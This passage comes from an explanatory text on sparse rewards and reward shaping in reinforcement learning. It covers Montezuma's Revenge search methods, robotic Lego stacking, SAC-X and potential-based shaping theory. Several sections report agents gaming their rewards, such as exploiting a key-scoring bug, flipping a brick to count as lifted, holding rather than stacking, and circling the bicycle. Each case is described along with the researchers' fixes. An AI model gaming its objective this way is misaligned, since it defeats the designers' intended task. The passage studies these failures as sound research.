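The resulting policies averaged 43,763 points, almost four times the best earlier result without demonstrations. Go-Explore changed the data and the starting point, but it kept the game score as the task reward and used novelty only to choose where to search. Training required a deterministic emulator that could restore earlier states, and researchers argued about whether such resets were fair. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that a game may need randomness when testing an agent, but that there is no reason to forbid determinism during training.

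Resets alone don't solve the game. UCT, a classical planning algorithm that also had full use of the emulator, scored 0 because there were too many possible futures to examine. Go-Explore did better by recording the places it had reached and choosing which to return to.

Carlson compares the methods more broadly, on 189 small two-dimensional worlds with mazes, chambers and bottlenecks, allowing one million steps in each. Within that budget, Go-Explore found the goal in 152 worlds and PPO found it in 3. Adding an RND bonus, which is meant to improve exploration, raised PPO's total only to 4. Go-Explore could restore saved states and the other two could not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Go-Explore's archive.

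Carlson also tried to improve Go-Explore by favouring cells on the edge of regions that the agent had walked around but never entered. With this change, the agent found the goal in 167 of the 189 worlds, but the change made no difference to the score on Montezuma's Revenge. There, the agent seldom encircled a room before entering it, although when it did, it usually got in sooner with the change.

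### Search first, policy afterwards

Mhammedi and Cohan, at Google Research, also separate finding a route from learning a policy, but their search needs no hand-designed cells. It runs 128 copies of the game in four groups of 32. The program picks a random action for each copy and mostly holds it for 5 to 15 steps. When a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a clone of the group's current winner, which is the surviving copy with the most points. Points are rare, so copies are usually tied, and the program then picks the one whose screen has the highest RND error. Every 10 to 20 rounds, the whole group moves to the winner's position. If every copy in a group loses a life, the group restarts from one to three checkpoints back.

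Mhammedi and Cohan explain why cloning helps with a small example. A tree has one correct path. At each node on it, one branch continues the path and the other leads into a trap, where four of every six branches are dead ends. Let $x_i$ be the expected share of copies on the correct path at depth *i*. Half of them stay on it at the next step. All of the copies that were on the path survive that step, but only a third of those in traps do, so after the survivors have replaced the dead,

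$$x_{i+1} = \frac{x_i/2}{(1+2x_i)/3} = \frac{3x_i}{2(1+2x_i)}$$

The share starts at 1, falls to 1/2, 3/8 and then 9/28, and never drops below 1/4. A single random walk, by contrast, stays on the path to depth D with probability 2^−D.

This works because the traps kill the agents that leave the correct path. If they didn't, the share of agents on that path would halve at every step, and the number of actions needed would again grow exponentially with the path's length. On the 20-state chain from the previous section, all the survivors are on the correct path, so a population of 128 would almost certainly reach the end in 20 rounds. That takes about 2,600 actions, compared with around two million for random play.

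On Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, the search found routes worth an average of 98,249 points over 100 runs of 400 million frames. Each run took about 11 hours on one AI accelerator chip and 129 ordinary processors. When the search chose winners at random among the survivors instead of using the RND signal, it never finished level 1. The search therefore needed RND's novelty measure, which had yielded 8,152 points when used as a reward to train a policy. Mhammedi and Cohan argue that the waste comes from repeatedly retraining a policy to maximize a bonus that keeps changing. Their results fit that explanation, although the search also used resets and RND did not.

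Policies trained with a version of the backward curriculum, using ten routes each, averaged 196,312 points under sticky actions, with the ten training runs ranging from about 130,000 to 263,000. Training a policy took 15 to 20 billion frames, several times more than finding its ten routes. For this game, finding a first success now takes fewer frames than training a policy from such routes, provided that one can save and restore the game.

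### Points without progress

The 2026 search also found a bug that lets the agent score repeatedly without progressing through the game. Each level has a middle room with a torch and a rolling skull. If the explorer jumps left from the right-hand rope while carrying a key and touches the skull's platform, the game removes the key and awards points as if the explorer had used it. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can fetch it and repeat this indefinitely. Mhammedi and Cohan found no earlier record of the bug.

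The search always picks the copy with the most points, so the loop would have trapped it on one level. The researchers wrote a detector that checks whether the agent has just scored in the middle room while jumping from the rope. If so, the program marks that copy as dead. They also had to handle a second, well-known exploit during testing. An agent that repeats a certain sequence of actions can stay in a treasure room and keep collecting 1,000-point rewards without moving to the next level. Their evaluation discards any game with 30 or more of these rewards in a row.

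Several of Mhammedi and Cohan's best policies are harder to judge. They walk back and forth between the first room and its neighbour, waiting for the key to reappear, instead of travelling to distant rooms for other keys. Mhammedi and Cohan count this as legitimate because some levels need the first room's key more than once. The policies complete levels faster this way.

People usually treat an Atari score as the true objective, and by that standard an agent repeating the loop is playing very well. If the aim is to get through the pyramid, the score is a proxy, and it goes wrong where it rewards partial progress. A reward of 1 for finishing the level would give nothing for the loop or for collecting treasure endlessly, but it would be far harder to learn from.

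Small penalties can also hurt training, as they did on Mountain Car. Pitfall, another Atari game, has only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms, and many ordinary actions lose a few points. Standard algorithms learned to stand still or shuffle about near the start. Ecoffet and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that looks for survivors after a disaster. If it is also told to avoid damaging itself, it may learn not to search, because early in training it is much more likely to damage itself than to find anyone.

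### Reading the scores

The scores in this section come from different tests, and ranking the methods by them would be a mistake.

| Method | What it changed | Extra access | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based bonus (2016) | Reward | None | 6,600 | Amount of noise varies between studies |
| RND | Reward | None | 8,152 | Sticky actions |
| Ape-X DQfD | Data and training objective | Human recordings | 29,384 | Little noise |
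| Single-demonstration curriculum | Starting point | One recording, saved states | 74,500 | One agent, little noise; about 10,000 with sticky actions |
| Go-Explore | Data and starting point | Saved states, deterministic training | 43,763 | Mean, random test |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | Same | Same, plus position, room and keys | 666,474 | Mean, random test |
| 2026 tree search, then curriculum | Data and starting point | Saved states, loss of life, bug detector | 196,312 | Mean, sticky actions |

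The curriculum's 74,500 isn't directly comparable to Go-Explore's 43,763, because the first is one agent's score in a nearly deterministic game and the second is an average under random disturbances. A fairer comparison is between the curriculum's 10,000 and the 2026 search's 196,312, because both are for policies under sticky actions, though the curriculum's 2018 agent faced them only at test time. Some published scores are for routes found before any policy was trained to follow them. Carlson's median of 31,400 for Go-Explore, for example, is for the best route in its archive after 60 million frames.

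In the table, the second version of Go-Explore has an average score about fifteen times that of the first. Its best run scored more than 18 million points and passed 1,441 levels. This version uses simple hand-written detectors to extract the explorer's position, the room, the level and the keys from the screen, and the archive uses these to define its cells. The final policy still receives only pixels.

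### A player who knows what a key is for

Those detectors contain a small amount of human knowledge, namely that the explorer's location and having a key both matter. Carlson found a similar effect when the search could also recognise doors and keys. The median value of the search's best route rose from 31,400 to 36,000, mostly because the search gave priority to places with those features.

A person starts the game knowing much more than this. They know that ladders are for climbing and that skulls are probably dangerous, and they infer from the locked doors that the key is worth having. None of this knowledge comes from the score. They try to reach the key from the first minute, and fail mainly by mistiming jumps.

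Large language models also start with knowledge of this kind, and evidence from other games suggests that they can use it. An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports that the model finished the game in about 3,300 tool calls, without a walkthrough or scripted help. The game paused while the model was reasoning, so this result also relied on special access, though not on the ability to return to earlier states.

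Portal is a famous game, and Astra has very likely read descriptions of its puzzles. If so, other people had already done some of the exploring for it. Memory of a particular game is a less plausible explanation for its success on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in a setup that let the model keep its earlier reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among members of the public who completed it. Random search would take far more actions, so the model must be using more general knowledge of how games and objects tend to work.

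The model didn't learn by trial and error from a reward in either case, so these results change the odds of the first success without making sparse rewards more informative. A player with a 1 in 10 chance of getting each of the first room's five steps right reaches the key in 1 in 100,000 attempts. A player who knows where to go and gets each step right 90% of the time reaches it in 59% of attempts. If training began with that second player, the same 100 points would separate good attempts from bad ones within the first few games.

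## Stacking Lego bricks with a simulated arm

Montezuma's Revenge came with partial rewards, but in robotics the designer usually has to write them. At DeepMind, Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). They tried a success-only reward, several sets of partial rewards, and different starting positions.

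The arm has six joints and its hand has three more, and at each step the agent sets the speed of all nine. It receives the joint angles and the positions of both bricks as numbers, so it doesn't need to find the bricks in a camera image. An episode lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and normally starts with both bricks on the table. The success-only reward is 1 on every step at which the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. An agent that stacks the bricks at step 50 and keeps them stacked gets a total reward of about 100, so the total depends on speed as well as success.

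The learning algorithm was a version of DDPG, which adapts Q-learning to continuous actions. The agent can't compare every possible combination of nine speeds, so a second neural network outputs an action, and training adjusts that network to raise the action's estimated value. The algorithm also stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly.

### Each half was learnable alone

Popov and colleagues first split the task into two parts. In the first, the agent had to lift a brick off the table. In the second, it started out already holding the brick and had to stack it. The success-only reward was enough for both parts because random movements sometimes succeeded.

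The amount of practice needed depended heavily on how many times the algorithm updated its networks per step. The original DDPG makes one update per step. After a million steps, it had made no apparent progress on stacking a held brick, and only a few of its agents had learned to grasp. With 40 updates per step, the first successful policies appeared after about 200,000 steps for stacking and 300,000 for grasping. The reward was the same, so someone who had tried only the original algorithm could easily have blamed the reward for a failure caused by too few updates.

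On the full task, the success-only reward produced no learning even with the improved algorithm. The agent now had to both lift the brick and stack it within one 7.5-second episode. Suppose, for illustration, that random movement lifts the brick in one episode out of 500, and that a held brick ends up stacked in one out of 500. Both would happen about once in 250,000 episodes, or 37.5 million steps. This estimate is optimistic, because a brick lifted late in the episode leaves little time for stacking.

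### Adding rewards for the subtasks

The researchers then added rewards for getting part of the way. At each step, the agent received the reward for the most advanced stage it had reached:

| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Moving the fingers toward the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as the distance shrinks |
| Fingers around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick more than 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
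| First brick lifted and approaching its place on the second | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as the distance shrinks |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

The two distance terms use the function

$$1 - \tanh^2(w\,d)$$

where *d* is the distance and *w* sets how quickly the reward falls off. The function is 1 at zero distance and close to 0 far away. The first distance term multiplies it by 0.125. The second multiplies it by 0.25 and adds the 0.25 for a lifted brick.

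Popov and colleagues trained ten agents under each of four versions of the reward:

| Reward | Result with both bricks starting on the table |
|---|---|
| Stacking only | No learning |
| Stacking and grasping | Learned to grasp, but very slowly |
| Stacking, grasping and reaching | Learned to grasp much sooner, but got no further |
| All of these plus the distance terms | Learned the full task |

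The full version took less than 10 million steps, which would be under ten hours of practice on 16 real robots.

The third result is odd because an agent that has learned to grasp is in much the same position as one that starts with the brick in its hand, and agents that started that way had learned to stack from success alone. One likely reason for the difference is the grasping reward itself. When only stacking was rewarded, an agent lost nothing by fumbling with the brick, but once holding it earned 0.25 a step, anything the agent tried that made it drop the brick also lost it that reward.

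### Three ways the partial rewards failed

While designing these rewards, the researchers ran into several failures they hadn't expected, and they describe three.

In the first case, the agent learned a grasp that didn't work for stacking. The grasping reward depends only on the brick's height, so the agent earns the same reward whether or not a finger blocks the brick's underside. It keeps whichever grip it finds first, and the problem appears only when it tries to put the brick down.

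In the second case, the agent held the brick and never stacked it, because trying to stack it would have ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began.

In the third, the agent flipped the brick over. The program measured the brick's height at its bottom face, so turning the brick upside down counted as lifting it. This became a well-known example of reward hacking after Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) described it in *Specification gaming*, a post on DeepMind's blog. The post gives the impression that the reward grew with the height of the bottom face. A reader asked why, in that case, the agent hadn't put the upside-down brick on top of the other one, which would have raised that face further. Krakovna explained in the comments that the reward was a fixed amount for having the bottom face more than 3 cm up. Flipping the brick on the table was the easiest way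 to get it, and stacking it upside down would have earned no more grasping reward.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller definition of stacking, in which the red brick's top face must be above its bottom face, and that bottom face must line up with the top of the blue brick. As with the broken glass in the mug example, the designer has to think of each condition in advance or notice the failure afterwards.

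In *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model on videos of successful attempts to recognise which stage of a task the robot has reached. The agent gets no reward for stages after grasping until a separate network classifies the grip in the image as stable. This check helps with false grasps, but a stable grip can still be wrong for the next stage.

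### Holding the brick or trying to stack it

Some simple arithmetic shows how the second failure can happen. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose 100 steps remain and the agent earns 0.5 a step for holding the brick near its target. If it keeps holding, it earns 50. If it tries to stack the brick, it goes through 10 unrewarded steps and then earns 1 a step for the remaining 90 if it succeeds, or nothing if it fails. With a probability of success *p*, the attempt is worth 90*p*, so it is better than holding only if

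$$p > \frac{50}{90} \approx 56\%$$

More generally, if *T* steps remain, holding earns *h* per step and the attempt has *g* unrewarded steps, the agent needs

$$p > \frac{hT}{T-g}$$

The threshold rises as time runs out. It is 75% with 30 steps left, and with 20 left, an attempt that is certain to succeed earns only as much as holding the brick. The threshold is lower if the agent can recover from a failure. If the agent needs another 30 steps to pick the brick up again and then goes back to holding it, a failed attempt earns a total reward of 30, and the threshold with 100 steps left drops to a third.

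An agent that has just learned to grasp might succeed in 1% of its attempts to stack. Under the first set of assumptions, each attempt is worth 0.9 on average, compared with 50 for holding the brick, so the agent correctly learns to hold on. An agent that succeeded 95% of the time would earn 85.5 by stacking. The best policy under this reward therefore still stacks the bricks, but the agent has to get through a long period in which practising lowers its return. PPO had the same problem on the combination lock where each correct step carried a small penalty.

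The problem would be far worse if success ended the episode with a single reward of 1, because holding the brick for three steps would then earn more than stacking it. Zhou, Raman and colleagues calculate how large a one-off reward for success must be in *Tiered Reward* (2022). An agent that collects *r* at every step forever has a discounted return of *r*/(1 − γ), and the reward for reaching the goal must exceed that. For a holding reward of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, it must be more than 50.

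For tasks with several stages, Zhou and colleagues make all the rewards zero or negative and separate those of neighbouring stages by a factor of more than 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an agent might receive 0 for a finished stack, −1 a step for holding the brick and a little below −100 a step for being near it. This removes the incentive to linger, because the penalties stop only when the agent finishes. It also gives the agent a strong reason not to fall back a stage. If setting the brick down meant ten steps at −100, the total penalty for those steps would be more than 950 after discounting, compared with 100 for holding the brick forever. The designer still has to make sure there is no gap between one stage's reward and the next.

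In *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem* (2026), robots arrange up to 30 cubes, and a placed cube can be knocked over. The agent needs some reward for holding a partial arrangement, or it would place new cubes carelessly. After discounting, the reward for keeping the current cubes in place forever adds up to at most 2, while completing the arrangement earns nearly 4. The agent also gets a bonus for placing each cube, but only the first time, so it can't earn the bonus again by knocking the cube down and replacing it.

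*Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* (2025) describes a method that changes the rewards during training. When an episode ends at a particular stage, the method increases the rewards for moving past that stage and reduces the others. An agent that has learned to pick up an object therefore gets less and less reward for doing so. The paper also reports that agents trained without staged rewards tended to kick the object to its destination, which a reward for delivery alone doesn't rule out.

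Yang and colleagues' reward, by contrast, rises almost to its maximum before the task is finished. With four stages, a robot that is 80% of the way through the last one receives 0.95 a step, against 1 for success. The robot therefore has little reason to risk the final movement if a mistake would lose it the 0.95. Even so, on several of the harder tasks among the 14 simulated ones tested, agents trained on this reward did as well as or better than agents trained on handwritten dense rewards. A small final increase may be enough when the reward keeps rising until the task succeeds.

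### Starting along a successful path

Popov and colleagues also tried leaving the reward unchanged and varying where episodes began. In their first version, some episodes began with both bricks on the table and others with one brick already in the hand. This helped with all three sets of partial rewards. With the grasping reward alone, for example, some agents learned the full task. The success-only reward still produced no learning, even though it had been enough to learn each half of the task separately.

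The second version used a controller that could already do the task. At the start of each episode, the program ran this controller for a random number of steps, up to the number it usually needed to finish, and then let the learning agent take over. Some episodes began with the hand moving toward the brick, others with the brick in the air, and a few with the stack almost complete. The agent then had 50 steps in training, but when tested it had to do the whole task within 150 steps.

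With these starting points, all the agents learned a reliable policy from the success-only reward within 1 million steps, equivalent to less than an hour of practice on 16 robots. The starting points covered the whole path throughout training, whereas in the curriculum for Montezuma's Revenge the starting point moved backward as the agent improved.

The comparison with 10 million steps for the partial rewards makes this method look more efficient than it is, because the million steps don't include the work of producing the controller. If nobody has a working controller, a person has to demonstrate the task, or someone has to train a controller another way, possibly with the partial rewards that the new starting points were meant to replace.

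In a final test from 1,000 random starting positions, the trained policies succeeded in 99.2% of attempts at grasping, 98.2% at stacking a held brick and 95.5% at the full task. Popov and colleagues do not say which reward or choice of starting points produced each figure.

Random starting points along a demonstration aren't always enough. In *DemoStart*, Bauza, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated arm with a three-fingered hand to insert a plug into a socket. They used a success-only reward and 20 recorded demonstrations, which took half an hour to collect. Agents that began 80% of their episodes at random points in those recordings never learned the task.

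Bauza and colleagues' solution was to train only from starting points where the outcome was uncertain, since identical outcomes teach the agent nothing. The program tries each candidate four times with the current policy, and uses it for training if some attempts succeed and others fail. If the chance of success from a given start is *p*, the chance of a mixed result is

$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

which is 88% at *p* = 0.5 but only 4% at *p* = 0.01 or 0.99. This filter raised the success rate from 0% to 97.2%. A preference for starting points early in the demonstrations, which kept the agent from practising too much on the awkward grips in the recordings, raised it to 99.6%. A simpler filter that kept any starting point with at least one success scored 0%, presumably because it let through too many starts that the agent had already mastered. The method uses a lot of computing power, since the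 program throws away most of the attempts.

The researchers also had to correct the success condition on an easier task, lifting the plug. The agent first learned to flick the plug into the air, which satisfied a height test for an instant, so they required it to hold the plug up for half a second.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) uses no demonstrations. Its program, OmniReset, generates four kinds of starting position: the hand somewhere above the table, the hand close to the object, the object in a stable grip, and the object at or near its goal. To produce the last kind, it places the object at the goal and dislodges it with small random forces. Throughout training, episodes start from a random mixture of all four kinds. The user has to specify only the object, its goal positions and the area in which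 the robot works.

OmniReset learned to stack cubes, screw in a table leg and insert a drawer, among other tasks, and did much better than methods that had 100 demonstrations each. It learned first from positions near the goal and then from further away, without anyone scheduling that order. The reward wasn't quite success-only, because it included up to 0.2 a step for keeping the hand near the object and the object near its goal, compared with 1 for success. Yin and colleagues report that moderate changes to these weights made little difference and that the range of starting positions mattered more. Removing the distance rewards completely would have given stronger evidence. After transfer to a real robot, the success rates were 85% for inserting a peg, 56% for the table leg and 15% for the drawer.

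### Practising other tasks along the way

A year after the Lego study, an overlapping team at DeepMind found a way to use subtasks without adding their rewards together. *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) describes the method, called Scheduled Auxiliary Control, or SAC-X. The team used the same type of simulated arm and rewarded the agent only for successfully stacking one block on another. The agent received a reward of 1 when the upper block was touching another object but not the robot or the ground, so a block still in the gripper didn't count.

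Alongside stacking, the agent had 13 auxiliary tasks, each with its own reward. They included touching something, moving a block, bringing two blocks within 10 cm of each other and getting one block above the other. SAC-X trains a separate policy for each task, though the policies share part of their neural network. An episode works like this:

1. A scheduler picks a task, and that task's policy controls the arm for 180 steps.
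2. The scheduler picks again, and the new policy takes over wherever the first one left the arm and the blocks.
3. The program stores everything that happened and works out what reward each task would have given at every step. All the policies then learn from the same data.

A policy that moves a block leaves the hand next to it, where another policy can more easily discover lifting. The stacking policy can learn from a success that happened while a different policy was in control. The stacking policy's reward doesn't encourage it to keep hold of the block, because it receives nothing for touching or holding it.

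In the simplest version, the scheduler chooses at random. A more advanced scheduler chooses task *k* with probability

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\bar R_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{\bar R_j/\eta}}$$

where $\bar R_k$ is the average stacking return after choosing *k* in recent episodes, given any earlier choice in the same episode, and η controls how strongly the scheduler favours the best option. Until the first successful stack, all the averages are zero and this scheduler also chooses at random.

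With the random scheduler, the agent learned to stack reliably after about 5,000 episodes on each of 36 simulated arms, and with the learned scheduler it was somewhat faster. DDPG, trained with only the stacking reward, learned nothing. An agent that trained all the policies but used only the stacking policy to control the arm learned later and less reliably, so practising the other tasks helped. On a harder task, putting two blocks into a box with a lid, only the version with the learned scheduler succeeded.

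The 5,000 episodes per arm come to about 65 million steps, compared with under 10 million for the full set of partial rewards in the Lego study. This comparison is rough because the blocks and episode lengths were different, and Riedmiller and colleagues ran many arms in parallel, which saved time but used more data. On a single real arm with simpler controls, their method learned to lift a block in about ten hours.

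SAC-X still depends on a designer to choose useful tasks for the agent to practise. One of its auxiliary tasks was to get one block above and close to the other, which is nearly stacking it. When Bauza and colleagues applied SAC-X to their plug task, it reached 99.2%, almost the same as their own method, but only after they had found suitable auxiliary rewards by trial and error. With a plain reward for reaching the plug, the hand learned to arrive with its fingers badly placed for grasping, much like the bad grip in the Lego study, so they had to add a term that kept the fingers straight.

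## A simulated bicycle and the theorem on safe shaping

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They first taught it only to balance, as Randløv (1998) describes in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step the agent received the bicycle's tilt, how the tilt was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. The only feedback was a penalty for falling over.

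That penalty is as sparse as a success-only reward, but the agent received it constantly. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. If later penalties are discounted, a late fall lowers the return less than an early one, so even these short rides had different returns and the agent could learn from them. The agent fell about 500 times on average before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

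The next task was to ride to a target 1,000 metres away. An agent that has just learned to balance will almost never ride a kilometre in the right direction by chance, so a reward for arriving would have been zero in practically every episode. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a reward for riding toward the target, but no penalty for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They point out, in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that their reward function rewarded this circling. Circles of a certain size are also very stable on a bicycle.

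Suppose the agent earns 0.01 for each metre gained, nothing for a metre lost, and 1 for arriving. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle gets 60 metres closer to the target during one half of each lap and 60 metres further away during the other half, so each lap earns 0.6. Riding straight to the target earns 10 for the distance and 1 for arriving, a total of 11, and then the episode ends. After 19 laps, or about 3.6 kilometres, the circling agent has earned 11.4 and can keep circling.

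Circling earns only about a third as much per metre as riding straight. It earns more in total because it never has to stop, so heavy discounting would remove the problem in this example. DeepMind's post on specification gaming describes a similar failure in the boat-racing game Coast Runners, where a reward for hitting green blocks along the track made going in circles the best policy.

### Charging for lost ground

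An obvious repair is to charge the agent for each metre lost at the same rate. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this idea into a general rule in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the *potential*, which assigns a number to every state. Whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

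The potential is like height on a hill, where the agent gains reward by climbing and loses it by descending. The theorem is that adding F to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses.

The proof is short. Grześ (2017) writes it out for episodes of finite length in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_N, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

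$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^{i}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\right] = \gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives in the state and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Both copies have the same discount, so they cancel. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent doesn't control where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every episode from that start by the same amount and can't change how those episodes rank. If episodes never end, the last term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

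This preserves the gaps between policies as well as the best policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original, as Klassen notes. The shaped reward represents the task exactly as well as the original does, so any faults in the original remain.

For the bicycle, let Φ be 0.01 times the number of metres the agent has moved closer to the target since the start, and let γ = 1. A lap of the circle now earns 0.6 on one half and loses 0.6 on the other, for a total of zero. An agent that rides straight to the target collects 10 on the way, loses that 10 on the final step because the potential of a finished episode is zero, and keeps the 1 for arriving. An agent that falls after riding 700 metres towards the target loses the 7 it had collected.

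The Lego arm's grasping reward differed because the agent received it at every step the brick stayed up. A potential-based version would add reward once when the brick rises and subtract the same amount when the brick drops or the episode ends.

### Where the episode ends

Omitting the 10-point penalty that an agent receives when it succeeds is a mistake, even though the penalty looks perverse. Grześ shows why with an agent that chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If these potentials stay in place at the end, the agent compares 1000γ with 100 + 10γ, and it prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. If both final potentials are set to zero, the agent compares 0 with 100 again.

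This could happen with the bicycle even when the potential looks sensible. Suppose there are two routes. On the first, the agent reaches the target half the time and otherwise falls almost immediately. The second always leads to a locked gate 10 metres short of the target, where the agent waits until time runs out. With the final charge, the first route is worth 0.5 more than the second, as it is without shaping. Without the charge, the first route is worth 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 and the second 9.9, so the best policy is to ride to the gate and wait.

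In a task with a time limit, an episode can stop in almost any state. Grześ requires the potential to be zero in whichever state the episode stops, but the same state keeps its usual potential when the agent only passes through it. He had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but this fails because the states just before the end can have different potentials, and the agent then keeps the difference.

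### Necessary in what sense

Ng and colleagues also prove that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting. An added reward is a difference of potentials only if it adds up to the same total along every route between any two states. Suppose a first route from A to B earns 3 more in added rewards than a second. A task's original reward could favour the second route by 2, and the added reward would then reverse the choice.

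Under the converse, a bonus without the potential form can still be harmless in some tasks. A bonus of 0.1 per step doesn't change which behavior is best if all episodes last exactly 100 steps, but it rewards stalling if the agent can delay the end. A designer who knows the environment well can therefore safely use some rewards that the theorem doesn't cover. The potential form guarantees safety without requiring that knowledge. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Evan Porteus had published a similar result in 1975, and a 2022 paper by Jenner and colleagues proved a converse under weaker assumptions about how states follow one another.

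### The same best policy, learned at different speeds

The theorem compares policies, and has no bearing on how long an agent takes to find a good one. Wiewiora (2003) made this plain for Q-learning in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. He considers two agents with the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards. The other doesn't, but its initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state. On the first update, with the shaped agent's estimates starting at zero, its error is

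$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\cdot 0 - 0$$

and the unshaped agent's error is

$$r + \gamma\left[0+\Phi(s')\right] - \left[0+\Phi(s)\right]$$

These are equal, so both agents change their estimates by the same amount. By induction, this holds for every later update. The estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all the actions in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by comparing their estimates, such as picking the highest estimate and occasionally acting at random, therefore makes the same choices for both agents.

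For tabular Q-learning, then, potential-based shaping is another way to supply initial value estimates. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use those estimates to give the agent what they know about how to do the task.

A bad starting guess can be very costly. Take the 20-state chain, where a wrong action ends the episode, and a Q-learning agent that recognises each state, always picks the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. With γ = 1, three constant potentials give very different results:

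| Φ in every unfinished state | Shaping reward for a mistake | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | First success after about a million episodes |
| 1 | −1 | First success by the 21st episode |
| −1 | +1 | Agent almost always gets stuck repeating an early mistake |

With Φ = 1, each mistake immediately lowers the estimate for the action that caused it, so the agent never repeats that mistake. With Φ = −1, each mistake raises the estimate, while the estimates for untried actions stay at zero. The best policy is the same in all three cases. Wiewiora warns that starting with estimates below their true values can make the search for a goal exponentially slow in other tasks too.

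*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same effect by adding a constant *b* to the potential. This doesn't change how the potential ranks states, but it adds −(1 − γ)*b* to the shaping reward on every ordinary step. At γ = 0.99 and *b* = 10, this is a penalty of 0.1 per step, which makes the agent favour untried actions.

Shaping does even less for the basic policy-gradient rule in the first section. That rule uses only the return of the whole episode, which shaping changes by the same −Φ(s₀) in every episode. Once the baseline has adjusted, the updates are the same as without shaping. If the mug robot fails in every episode, all its returns are still equal, even if it got closer to the shelf in some. Shaping can help a policy-gradient method that also learns value estimates and uses them to evaluate individual actions.

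### The ideal potential

The most useful potential is the optimal value function V\*, which gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it acts as well as possible from there on. With Φ = V\*, the expected shaped reward of an action is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V^{*}(s')\right] - V^{*}(s)$$

This is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any worse one. The agent can then find the best action by looking one step ahead, so credit assignment is no longer a problem.

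On the chain, V\* is 1 in every unfinished state, because an agent that acts correctly from there always succeeds. The potential in the second row of the table is therefore the ideal one, and a designer could write it down without knowing any of the correct actions. The chain is unusual in this way. If a wrong action led into a long corridor with no exit instead of ending the episode, V\* would be 0 in that corridor. To write down the ideal potential, the designer would have to know which corridors have no exit, which is much of what the agent is supposed to learn.

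Designers therefore use approximations. Ng and colleagues tested shaping in a grid world where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. They estimated a square's value by dividing its distance to the goal by 0.8 and making the result negative, so a square 8 moves away had a potential of −10. Shaping with either this estimate or half of it sped up learning. For a second task, in which the agent had to collect flags in a fixed order, they used a potential that rose with the number of flags collected. Distance to the goal alone would have been a poor guide there, because the next flag may lie away from the goal.

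A good estimate is harder to find for tasks such as theorem proving. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) derives an ideal potential from the value function, which stays high while a proof has no errors and collapses at the first mistake. The true value function isn't available, so the paper uses this potential only as a model for a good step reward and claims no guarantee from it.

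*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) instead uses the agent's own current value estimate as the potential. This takes no work from the designer, but before the first success those estimates contain no information about where the goal is. The potential also changes as the agent learns, whereas the original theorem assumes it is fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods with changing rewards and finds that it is still unknown how fast the shaping can change without destabilising the learner.

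### How much data shaping can save

For a long time, the theory of shaping was mostly about which policies stay optimal. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) asked whether shaping can also be proved to reduce the amount of data an agent needs. Their example is a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is somewhere to the right. Without guidance, the agent has to explore nearly the whole maze, but a rough idea of which states are valuable lets it skip the left half.

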